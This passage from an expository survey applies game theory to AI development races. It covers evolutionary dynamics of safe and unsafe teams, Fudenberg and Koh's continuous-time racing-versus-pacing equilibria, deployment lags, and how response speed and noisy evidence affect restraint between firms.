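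Suppose c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.2, and an unsafe team has a 50 per cent chance of being caught in each round. A safe team then earns 1 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team earns 0.96 against a safe rival and 1.2 against an unsafe one. A safe team earns more against either rival, so safety spreads and every team earns 1. If every team were unsafe, however, each would earn 1.2. Without monitoring, unsafe conduct would spread and each team would earn 1.6.

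Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of race need opposite rules in their middle zones. Short races need pressure towards safety, while long ones may need looser monitoring, so that teams take more risks. The recommendation for long races depends heavily on whose welfare counts. The model adds up the developers' earnings, and even in the version with shared risk, a disaster harms only teams in the race. If unsafe products also harmed their users or the public, a gain from 1 to 1.6 for developers could easily be a loss overall.

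The case for loosening also rests partly on how the model treats the conditional strategy. Without monitoring, this strategy has the advantage over unsafe conduct once p_r exceeds 0.25, although all-safe development is better for the teams only above 0.5. But against an unsafe rival, the conditional strategy plays Unsafe in every round except the first, and the payoff table does not reduce its payoff for the disaster risk. Including that risk would raise the 0.25 threshold to 0.5 and close the gap. Han and colleagues get the same 0.5 in their variant in which a disaster also destroys the other team's earnings.

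Teams might also punish each other for unsafe conduct. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy in which a team is always safe and slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, but slows itself down too. If the punishment is so strong that neither side makes progress, an unsafe team can no longer beat a punisher to the prize. The upper threshold then drops from 1 − 1/(3s) to 1 − 1/s, and the zone in which unsafe conduct spreads against the common interest disappears. But punishment can also suppress fast development where it would benefit everyone. Rewards, which speed up safe teams, avoid this problem in the cases where they work.

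In the models described so far, every team is equally likely to race every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed teams on networks where they raced only their neighbours. On a square grid, where every team has four or eight neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct became much rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few participants.

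### How conduct spreads

The thresholds say which conduct has the advantage, but not how teams come to adopt it. Evolutionary game theory assumes that successful strategies attract imitators. Its standard continuous model is the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of safe teams, and f_S and f_U are the average payoffs of safe and unsafe teams, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_S − f_U)

The share of safe teams, x, grows whenever safe teams earn more than unsafe ones. In a short race, safe teams earn f_S = x and unsafe teams earn f_U = g(1 + x), where g = s(1 − p_r). If g is above one half, unsafe conduct always takes over. If g is below one half, there is an unstable rest point at x = g/(1 − g). The population moves towards all safe if x starts above this point and towards all unsafe if it starts below. With s = 1.5, safety spreads only if more than 82 per cent of teams start out safe when p_r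 = 0.7, but this threshold falls to 18 per cent when p_r = 0.9.

In the usual discrete form, the ratio of safe to unsafe teams is multiplied by f_S/f_U in every period. At p_r = 0.9, if 30 per cent of teams are safe at the start, the share rises to 40, 56, 75 and 89 per cent over four periods. If it starts at 10 per cent, it falls to 6 and then 3 per cent.

Both versions have the same two end states and the same boundary between them. The boundary is the share of safe teams at which safe and unsafe teams earn the same, and it does not depend on how the model treats time. Above it, safe teams earn more and their share rises, while below it their share falls. A longer time step only moves the population further in the same direction, and shares must stay between 0 and 1. The population cannot overshoot the boundary, because overshooting requires a rest point that attracts and this one repels.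 The argument holds for any two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves.

Han and colleagues use a third method, which simulates a finite population of 100 teams. One team at a time compares itself with another and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the other team's payoff minus its own, and β sets how strongly teams respond to it. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random. A run of luck can now carry the population across the boundary, so neither end state is permanent. Over a very long time the population spends most of its time in the state that is easier to reach by chance, which is why the threshold is 0.78 and not 0.67.

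That long run can be too distant to matter in practice. Suppose all 100 teams are unsafe at the 0.78 threshold, with the standard values and β = 0.1. If one team becomes safe, the chance that it eventually converts all the others is less than one in a million billion, so the population effectively stays where it started, as in the replicator dynamics. With ten teams, the chance is about one in a thousand. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so luck could play a larger part among them than the simulations suggest.

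### When large steps produce cycles and chaos

Discrete time can change the outcome when each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare. The long race with a 50 per cent chance of being caught has this property if p_r is only 0.05. Among safe teams, an unsafe team earns 1.14 and a safe one earns 1. Among unsafe teams, a safe team earns 1.8 and an unsafe one earns 1.425. The payoffs are equal when 73 per cent of teams are safe, and the continuous replicator dynamics always settle at that mix.

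The usual discrete form does the same. As long as no payoff is negative, it never overshoots a mixed rest point between two strategies. In this example, once the population is close to the rest point, the remaining gap shrinks by about 8 per cent per period.

A different discrete form can overshoot. In the continuous replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio of safe to unsafe teams rises at the rate f_S − f_U, the difference between their payoffs. Suppose that teams learn the payoffs only at the start of each period of length h, and respond to those payoffs until the next one. The ratio is then multiplied by e^(h(f_S − f_U)) each period. Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, a standard method for learning from repeated choices. The length h also measures the strength of the response, because doubling the strength has the same effect as doubling the period.

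The rest point is stable only if

h × D × x*(1 − x*) < 2

where x* is the safe share at the rest point and D is the amount by which the advantage of being safe falls as the safe share goes from 0 to 1. Here x* is 0.73 and D is 0.515, so h must be below about 19.6. The table follows the percentage of safe teams from a start of 50.

| h | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
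| 10 | 50 | 76 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| 25 | 50 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 51 | 95 | 52 |
| 32 | 50 | 98 | 41 | 99 | 62 | 91 | 34 |

At h = 25, the population eventually alternates between 51 and 94 per cent, overshooting in both directions like Theocharis's three developers. At h = 32, it follows no repeating pattern. Two populations that start a tenth of a percentage point apart follow unrelated paths after about twenty periods, as is characteristic of chaos. The long-run average is still 73 per cent in both cases, because the ratio can stay within bounds only if its rises and falls cancel out. An analyst looking only at long-run averages would conclude that the population had settled.

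This kind of overshooting requires a long delay or a very strong response. With β = 0.1, as in the simulations of Han and colleagues, teams would have to keep copying each other for nearly 200 units of time using the same outdated payoffs. Overshooting cannot occur in those simulations because one team changes at a time and every comparison uses current payoffs.

When incentives run in a circle between two groups, discrete and continuous models behave differently however short the step. For example, developers may cut corners when inspections are rare, while inspectors check more often when corner-cutting is common. In the continuous replicator dynamics, the share of developers cutting corners and the share of inspectors checking circle their rest point forever, without moving closer or farther away. Under multiplicative weights with a fixed period between updates, each loop is slightly wider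 than the last. Euler's method produces the same widening in the predator-prey calculation, but here the steps can be real decisions rather than part of a numerical approximation.

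## Race games in continuous time

In a differential game, each player controls how fast some quantity changes, such as its own capability, and can adjust that speed at any instant instead of waiting for the next round. *Operator-Theoretic Methods for Differential Games* (2025) describes these games as a way to model interaction between agents in continuous time, for example when designing controllers for adversarial settings.

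An open-loop strategy in a differential game is a schedule, fixed at the start, that sets the player's speed at every date regardless of what rivals do. A feedback (or closed-loop) strategy sets a speed for every state of the game, so the player responds as the state changes. Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* that a Nash equilibrium in feedback strategies is time-consistent, meaning that players who reconsider halfway through have no reason to abandon their rules. Markov perfect equilibria have this property.

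### When a fixed plan is enough

Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) models a patent race as a differential game. Each firm chooses how fast to acquire knowledge, at a cost that rises with the square of its speed. Its chance of making the discovery at any instant is proportional to its speed. The first to succeed wins the patent, and all firms give up at a known final date.

In Reinganum's model, firms' strategies may depend on how much knowledge every firm has accumulated, but in equilibrium they depend only on the date. Suppose that two firms compete for a patent worth 1, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and five years to go. If a firm's annual hazard rate of discovery equals its research speed, Reinganum's formula gives a speed that rises from 0.67 at the start to 1.65 at the end. With four firms, each starts at 0.86, because more rivals raise effort when patent protection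 is perfect. If imitators also earn a reward, more rivals may lower effort.

A fixed plan works as well as a responsive one in this model because discovery is memoryless. A firm that has searched for four years without success is no closer to discovery than one that started yesterday, so its rivals have nothing to respond to. Reinganum warned that the result would not carry over to other assumptions about discovery.

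*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows how accumulated experience changes a race. In one of its examples, each of two firms becomes more likely to make the discovery the longer it works, and both would lose money if both stayed in the race to the end. One firm has a small head start. If firms could commit themselves at the outset, there would be an equilibrium in which the follower vows to stay and the leader drops out. If strategies must be optimal from every state, that vow is not credible and the follower drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. The leader would be the first to reach the level of experience at which staying is profitable even against a rival. The follower would then have to leave, so it has no reason to spend money until that point.

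A developer that slows down only as long as its rival does needs a responsive strategy too. A fixed schedule cannot express that condition.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model from the opening section, two firms develop at speeds between 0 and 1 while the safety threshold rises at a constant speed g below 1. There is no risk while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This hazard may jump at the threshold and then rise with distance above it, though not at an increasing rate. The hazard persists during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because the dangerous capability still exists.

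Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0

A firm that develops at full speed therefore raises its own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. If both firms do so, both profits grow at the rate α − β. The discount rate r must exceed α − β, or the value of racing forever could be infinite.

Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed in every state. The pacing strategy depends on where the firm stands:

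- A firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead and above the threshold may race a little further, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety arrives first, it advances at speed g. If it has too much to lose by waiting, it races forever.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until safety arrives, unless they are so far above it that they prefer to race forever.

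A firm can resume after a pause, unlike the firms that Fudenberg and Koh study in *Racing to Ruin*.

### The two cutoffs

Suppose first that the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above the threshold, and that both firms start level on the threshold. Per unit of current profit, the two joint outcomes are worth

joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). This cutoff is the profit growth that both firms give up by advancing at speed g instead of speed 1. Below it, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races sets the frontier by itself. Whatever its rival does, that firm faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

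The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm is ahead and on the threshold, it can slow to speed g and avoid the hazard until its rival draws level. Slowing reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress does the same damage either way, so β does not affect this cutoff. When λ is below (1 − g)α, the firm does better to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem combines the two conditions:

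- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is a Markov perfect equilibrium, and no such equilibrium has level firms pacing along the threshold forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard varies with distance, the theorem holds with λ replaced by the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a joint race from the threshold the same value.

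With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table also uses a discount rate of r = 3.

| Hazard λ | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

These rates are per unit of time, and the unit can have any length. If the unit is ten years, firms discount at 30 per cent a year, the profits of two racing firms grow by about 10 per cent a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. If the unit is one year, the profits of two racing firms grow 2.7-fold every year, and the lower cutoff is a hazard of 0.5 a year, or a 39 per cent chance of disaster within a year. So the faster AI profits grow, the more dangerous AI has to be before profit-seeking firms will slow down voluntarily.

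That condition is hard to meet, partly because these firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

### Why expectations decide the middle range

At λ = 0.9, each firm's payoff is 16 per cent higher if both pace than if both race. If they pace along the threshold, they face no risk of disaster. If they race, the probability that a disaster has occurred exceeds one half after 0.77 units of time. Yet both outcomes are equilibria with the same firms, technology and payoff functions.

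A firm that is level with a racing rival can't bring about the better outcome by slowing down, because the rival sets the frontier. The slower firm would lose ground without reducing the risk. A leader has more influence, but only while its lead lasts. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and the other values as above, a leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed g, its rival draws level after 0.2 units of time.

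The value of slowing down depends on what the leader expects the rival to do after drawing level. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.340 per unit of the leader's current profit, compared with 0.345 for racing straight away, so the leader races. If it expects the rival to pace from then on, slowing down is worth 0.370, so the leader slows down. Either expectation is correct if both firms hold it.

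The width of the middle range is (1 − g)β. If rivals did each other no harm (β = 0), the range would vanish and the hazard alone would determine the outcome. The range widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other, so the outcome depends on expectations in more cases. The theorem contains no rule for how firms revise their expectations, so it can't show whether two racing firms would ever switch to pacing.

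Letting strategies depend on the whole history, not just the current state, does little to widen the conditions under which firms can sustain pacing. Suppose both firms pace until either deviates, and then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same lower cutoff as before.

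Below that cutoff, firms that discount heavily enough must race from a tie on the threshold, even if their strategies can depend on history. Discounting is heavy enough when r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the worked example. With λ = 0.4, this requires r > 4.6, so the theorem does not rule out other outcomes when r = 3.

Cooperation is not necessarily safe either. In the middle range, if r + λ is below α, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent racing. Under this arrangement, both accept a hazard that pacing would have avoided.

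### When safety starts far behind

The pacing strategy leads to pacing only if safety is close enough to wait for. During a joint pause, profits stand still and the hazard continues. If the wait lasts w units of time, the value of waiting and then pacing is

1/(r + λ) + e^(−(r + λ)w) × (value of pacing − 1/(r + λ))

At λ = 0.9 this is 0.256 + 0.144e^(−3.9w), which falls to the value of racing, 0.345, at w = 0.12. If level firms would have to wait longer than that, they race forever, even though both are following the pacing strategy. At λ = 0.6, the longest acceptable wait is 0.04.

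With a time unit of ten years, these limits are about fifteen months and four and a half months. With a unit of one year, they are six weeks and two weeks. After 0.12 units of time, two firms that race from the threshold at λ = 0.9 leave the zone in which they would be willing to pause. If they adopted the pacing strategy after that, they would keep racing.

As the constant hazard rises, the longest time that level firms are willing to wait first increases, then decreases. With these values, it peaks at about 0.34 units of time, when the hazard is about 4.5. When the hazard is extreme, the firms will probably not survive until safety arrives, so waiting for it is worth little. The theorem's "pacing only" region therefore includes starting points from which both firms race until disaster strikes.

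A large lead can prevent pacing as well. At λ = 0.9, a leader on the threshold will slow down for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29. At λ = 0.6, the limit is about 0.04. A leader further ahead would have to wait longer for its rival and give up more in the meantime. This is also why the follower always races, since closing the gap makes slowing down more attractive to the leader. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however large its lead is.

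### Faster safety and more patient firms

If safety progress speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.6, which allowed both outcomes before, now allows only pacing. Faster safety progress encourages pacing because firms that pace along the threshold give up less growth. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also encourages racing, because racing firms pull away more slowly and so run less risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong, provided the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate.

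The second effect can still sustain racing as an equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above safety. As g approaches 1, the extra growth and extra risk from racing both shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches a limit. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium for any κ below 4, however close safety comes to matching the firms' full speed.

The discount rate does not affect the cutoffs, and it changes which outcomes are equilibria only when the hazard varies over time. If the hazard rises, a patient firm is more deterred from racing because the worst risks come late and it gives them more weight. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with g = 0.5 and κ = 6.41, the effective hazard is 1.12 at r = 2, where only pacing is an equilibrium; 0.9 at r = 3, where both pacing and racing are; and 0.47 at r = 7, where only racing is. Investors who want quick returns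 can therefore eliminate pacing, the safer outcome, as an equilibrium.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the games so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every instant. In practice, AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between development and deployment. A new model becomes visible, earns profit and creates risk only after this lag.

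A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then race for L units of time before its rival finds out. By that point it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. The firm gains from abandoning pacing only if this lead outweighs the hazard.

Take r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9. Before detection, the racing firm's profit grows at α − βg = 1.5, since its rival is still advancing at only half speed. After allowing for discounting and the chance of disaster, each unit of time multiplies its expected profit by e^(−2.4), because 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. After detection both firms race, profit grows at only α − β = 1, and the rate of decline becomes 2.9. The value of racing in secret is therefore

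(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9 = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

This equals 0.345, the value of joint racing, when L is zero, and rises towards 0.417 as the lag lengthens. It passes 0.400, the value of pacing, when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, at L = 0.61. Pacing is a Nash equilibrium for any lag up to that length.

The same calculation at λ = 0.6 gives 0.476 − 0.092e^(−2.1L), which is 0.385 at L = 0 and passes 0.400 at L = 0.09.

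| Hazard λ | Longest lag that allows pacing | Lead gained in that time | Extra profit from the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |

The last column compares the firm with an equally capable firm whose rival is level with it. Near the lower cutoff, firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, so even a 4 per cent advantage can tempt them to race. Below that cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. The permitted lag grows without limit near the upper cutoff. Above the upper cutoff, firms never gain from racing secretly, so they can pace at every lag without the threat of retaliation.

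If the unit of time is one year, the limit is about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at a hazard of 0.6. At the lower hazard, a firm that kept a model to itself for a few months before release would make pacing impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

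In the model, an unreleased system is harmless, which makes secrecy more attractive than it might otherwise be. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, the secret racer would bear the risk from the start but profit only later, and pacing would survive longer lags.

### When strategies do not determine what happens

In continuous time, a list of rules for every state may not determine how a game will go. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm races unless its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, when it advances at speed g. Suppose that both firms start at 0, the threshold starts at 0.2 and g = 0.5. The firms race and reach the threshold at t = 0.4.

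At that moment, the same pair of strategies allows two futures. The firms can stay on the threshold forever, at speed 0.5 and without risk, or they can race through it toward disaster. Racing through is consistent with the rule because the firms are on the threshold for only an instant, and the speed the rule sets for that instant adds nothing to capability. At λ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing through is worth 0.345.

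Reinganum avoided this problem by allowing only continuous strategies, in which a small change in the state produces at most a proportionate change in speed. This restriction guarantees a single path, but it would also exclude the pacing strategy, which drops from full speed to g at the threshold and to zero just above it.

Fudenberg and Koh instead regularise the paths. At each state, they allow any average of the speeds that the strategies prescribe there and at nearby states. At least one path always satisfies this condition, and there may be several. Each firm values a pair of strategies by the path that is best for it, and in equilibrium a single path must give both firms these values. The same convention applies when a firm considers deviating, so deviations also look as tempting as possible.

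The repair takes considerable work. If a rival's strategy depends only on the current state, a firm should have a best reply that also depends only on it. Fudenberg and Koh remark that this would follow immediately in a discrete-time version of their game but needs a separate proof in continuous time.

Decision periods give a unique path, but the path may depend on how long the periods are. If firms in the example above revise their speed every 0.1 units of time, they land exactly on the threshold at the fourth decision and pace from then on. If they revise it every 0.15 units, they are 0.05 below the threshold at one decision and 0.025 above it at the next, so they never meet the condition for slowing down and race forever. A sensible firm would choose an intermediate speed that brings it exactly to the threshold, but a modeller who copied the continuous rule into a stepwise simulation could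 get either result by accident.

Work on continuous-time games also uses discrete periods. To prove that a path exists, Fudenberg and Koh have firms keep each speed fixed for a short period, then shrink the period towards zero. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026) studies the opposite step, from continuous to discrete decisions, in a different game where the best feedback rule is not unique in some states. It examines how much each player gains or loses when the players decide only at sampling times while the positions keep changing continuously.

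### How much rests on the assumptions

The limit on speed is probably the most important restriction, because it rules out compounding. If A is the logarithm of some underlying capability, a constant speed corresponds to p = 1. With p above 1, the highest possible speed would keep rising.

If full speed were s instead of 1, the cutoffs would be (s − g)(α − β) and (s − g)α. Doubling full speed in the worked example raises them from 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 and 3, so a hazard of 0.9 no longer supports pacing. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, the cutoffs would be 1 and 2, and 0.9 would still be too low because both firms would be giving up twice as much growth per year to avoid the same annual risk. These comparisons hold full speed fixed within each game. Firms that foresaw an acceleration might abandon pacing earlier, or might pace to avoid reaching it.

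In the model, safety progress is exogenous, so firms can neither speed it up by spending money nor slow it down by pausing. This leaves out safety spending as a second way to reduce risk, along with the temptation to let a rival pay for it. Assuming that pauses don't slow safety progress may also make pacing look better than it is. If safety researchers need to learn from the newest systems, a pause in capability could delay the threshold that the firms are waiting for.

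With more than two firms, the direction of the effect is not obvious. Suppose each additional rival reduces a firm's profit at the same rate β. Extending the two-firm argument suggests that the lower cutoff for n firms would be (1 − g)(α − (n − 1)β), while the upper cutoff would stay at (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, the middle range would run from 0.75 to 1 for two firms and from 0.5 to 1 for three. A joint race is less profitable with more rivals, so pacing becomes worthwhile at a lower hazard. But the outcome then depends on expectations over a wider range of hazards, and more firms have to share those expectations.

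Development also costs nothing in the model. If it used up 10 per cent of profit at full speed and 5 per cent at half speed, the cutoffs in the worked example would fall to about 0.37 and 0.84, with the firms' strategies unchanged. Costs therefore favour pacing between evenly matched firms. When the gap is large, costs might instead discourage the follower, as in the patent races.

Finally, the hazard in the model depends only on the frontier. A firm that is behind adds no risk, however careless it is, so the pacing strategy can let followers race. Letting them race would be dangerous if they cut corners on safety.

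### The same three regions in rounds

A race played in rounds can produce the same pattern as the theorem. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses the two-company race that *Humans Are More Diverse* reproduces from Domingos and Han. A company that is unsafe in every round again loses everything with probability p_r. If each company is either always safe or always unsafe, the expected payoffs are as follows.

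| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − p_r) | 68(1 − p_r) |

Below p_r = 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. Between 0.515 and 0.921, it is also an equilibrium for both to be safe, and above 0.921 that is the only equilibrium. In this game, a setback ruins only the company that suffers it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's game a disaster ends both firms' profits. The three regions therefore don't depend on continuous time or on a shared catastrophe.

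Stafford and colleagues' finding that a safer technology can make a race more dangerous also holds in continuous time. In the worked example, a hazard of 1.1 leaves only the pacing equilibrium, so firms that start level on the threshold run no risk. Reducing the hazard to 0.4 replaces the pacing equilibrium with the racing one, and the chance of disaster within one unit of time rises from zero to 33 per cent.

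In some other models, the players face a different decision. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a continuous-time preemption game to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment even though the standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts delay. *The Power Game* (2026), an anonymous draft, models a race between two AI laboratories in discrete periods and uses continuous time only for local approximations.

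In the race in rounds, two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 0.13, but safe conduct becomes an equilibrium only at 0.515. Between these values, each company would prefer that both be safe but gains by being unsafe itself. Fudenberg and Koh's continuous-time game has no such gap when progress is visible, because pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard where both firms start to prefer it. A firm that breaks away in that game meets an immediate response and gets no more than the value of a joint race, whereas the always-safe company in the race in rounds never responds to its rival.

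The deployment lag brings the zone back. In the worked example, both firms prefer pacing when the hazard is 0.5 or higher, but with a very long lag, pacing requires a hazard close to 1. The zone therefore disappears when the rival can respond quickly, which could also happen in a game with short rounds and responsive strategies.

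## How fast rivals can observe and answer each other

A firm that breaks an understanding that both will go slowly earns extra profit until its rival notices and responds. In a race modelled in rounds, the rival can respond in the next round at the earliest, so the modeller's choice of round length also sets the minimum time that cheating goes unanswered.

Suppose that each of two firms earns profit at the rate R while both hold back, and at the lower rate P while both race. A firm that races alone earns T, which is more than R. Each firm holds back for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. A firm that cheats then earns T for one decision period of length h, and P after that. At a discount rate r, this is worth

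T(1 − e^(−rh))/r + Pe^(−rh)/r

Holding back forever is worth R/r, which is at least as much as cheating when

h ≤ ln[(T − P)/(T − R)] / r

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the limit is ln 2/r, or 0.69/r. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, firms can sustain restraint with decision periods of up to 6.9 years. Raising T to 50 shortens the limit to about five months. However large the temptation, firms can sustain restraint if decision periods are short enough, as long as both prefer joint restraint to joint racing.

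The race may also end before retaliation does much harm to the cheater. If the race has a constant hazard rate of ending, regardless of what the firms do, they discount later profits at r plus that rate. The table keeps r at 10 per cent.

| Rate at which the race ends (per year) | Longest period that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 years |
| 0.1 | 3.5 years |
| 0.4 | 1.4 years |
| 0.9 | 8.3 months |
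| 1.9 | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, the race lasts about six months on average, so a response that takes five months comes too late. If cheating also helps a firm win the race, as it does in the short races of Han and colleagues, retaliation is even less effective.

Firms can deter cheating with a milder threat than racing forever. With the same payoffs and decisions once a year, two years of joint racing are enough to cancel the gain from one year of cheating. A limited threat is also easier to believe, since after a breach both firms would be better off returning to restraint.

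The period h in the formula is the whole response lag, including the time a firm takes to learn what its rival has done. A firm that can change its plans every week but learns about its rival's conduct a year late is in roughly the same position as a firm that decides once a year. The lag between development and deployment weakens pacing in the same way.

### A known last round

Retaliation also requires a later round. Suppose both firms know that the race has exactly ten rounds. Nothing a firm does in round ten can bring a response, so both race. Since both know they will race in round ten whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by racing in round nine. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rules out restraint in a race with any known number of rounds. It doesn't apply when the end is uncertain, because another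 round may always follow.

The unravelling can start from a date before the end of the race. With yearly decisions and r at 10 per cent, restraint survives only if the race ends at a rate below 0.59 a year. If everyone knows that the rate will stay above this level from some date onwards, perhaps because the finish will be close by then, restraint fails after that date. The year before that date is then the last round in which restraint could have mattered, so restraint fails in that year too and, by the same reasoning, in each earlier year.

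In continuous time there is no last round, because another moment always lies between any given moment and the deadline. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as discrete time on an infinitely fine grid. They allow only strategies that lead to the same outcome in the limit, whichever sequence of finer grids the modeller uses. A firm can then hold back as long as its rival does, and respond at once if the rival races. A firm that cheats earns T for no time at all, so restraint can last until the deadline even when both firms know when it is.

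Stinchcombe's unpublished draft *Continuous Time Game Theory* (2013) gives an example in which cooperation depends on whether players ignore very small gains. Two players each earn 3 per unit of time if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player loses 1. The game lasts one unit of time, divided into very short steps. In an exact equilibrium, both players earn 0, however short the steps are. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who defects on the last step gains 1 times the length of that step, while a player who defects earlier loses. With 1,000 steps, the most anyone can gain by defecting is 0.001, compared with the 3 earned by cooperating throughout. If players ignore gains that small, cooperation can last to the end.

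Simon and Stinchcombe prove a general version of this link. For every equilibrium in continuous time that is optimal after every history, a fine enough grid of decision times has a nearby set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. So a modeller who uses continuous time for a race with a known end is assuming either that firms respond instantly or that they pass up very small gains. The second assumption is reasonable when profits arrive evenly, but much less so when a large prize goes to whoever is ahead at the deadline, because the last step may decide who gets it.

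Fast responses make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. In Stinchcombe's example, the players can also defect throughout, or reach any average payoffs in between, as long as each player gets at least 0. Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested games of this kind with human players in *A Continuous Dilemma*.

Instant responses also create a technical problem, which is why Simon and Stinchcombe restrict the strategies players can use. Suppose player 1 is active exactly when player 2 has just been idle, and player 2 is active exactly when player 1 has just been active. If they play in rounds, they cycle through the four combinations of active and idle. As the rounds get shorter, the cycle speeds up without limit, and Stinchcombe shows that in continuous time no course of play obeys both rules at any moment after the start.

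### When the evidence is noisy

The discussion so far assumes that a firm knows for certain whether its rival has raced. Real evidence, such as electricity use, chip orders or hiring, is noisy. When evidence is noisy, shorter periods can make restraint harder. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed this in 1991 for partners who cannot observe each other's effort. Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in 2007 that two firms that see only noisy market prices cannot collude if information arrives continuously and they can adjust their output often enough.

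A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose both firms watch one public indicator that rises faster if either of them races. Over a year, a cheater shifts the reading by one standard deviation of its random noise. At the end of each period, the firms compare the reading with an agreed alarm level, and if it is higher, both race forever. Let u be the chance of an alarm when both have held back, and v the chance when one has cheated. Restraint is an equilibrium when

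(T − R)(e^(rh) − 1 + u) ≤ (R − P)(v − u)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this becomes v − 2u ≥ e^(rh) − 1. The chance of a false alarm, u, counts twice because alarms that would have happened without cheating don't deter it, and because false alarms shorten the period of restraint that a cheater puts at risk. The table uses r = 10 per cent and, in each row, the alarm level that maximises v − 2u.

| Period | False alarm (u) | Alarm after cheating (v) | v − 2u | Needed | Restraint? |
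|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | No |
| 3 months | 5.1% | 12.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% | Barely |
| 1 year | 11.6% | 42.3% | 19.1% | 10.5% | Yes |
| 4 years | 8.9% | 74.3% | 56.5% | 49.2% | Yes |
| 6 years | 6.6% | 82.7% | 69.5% | 82.2% | No |

Restraint works when periods last between about three months and just under five years. As before, longer periods let a cheater earn too much. The upper limit is below 6.9 years because the firms sometimes miss cheating and sometimes punish by mistake.

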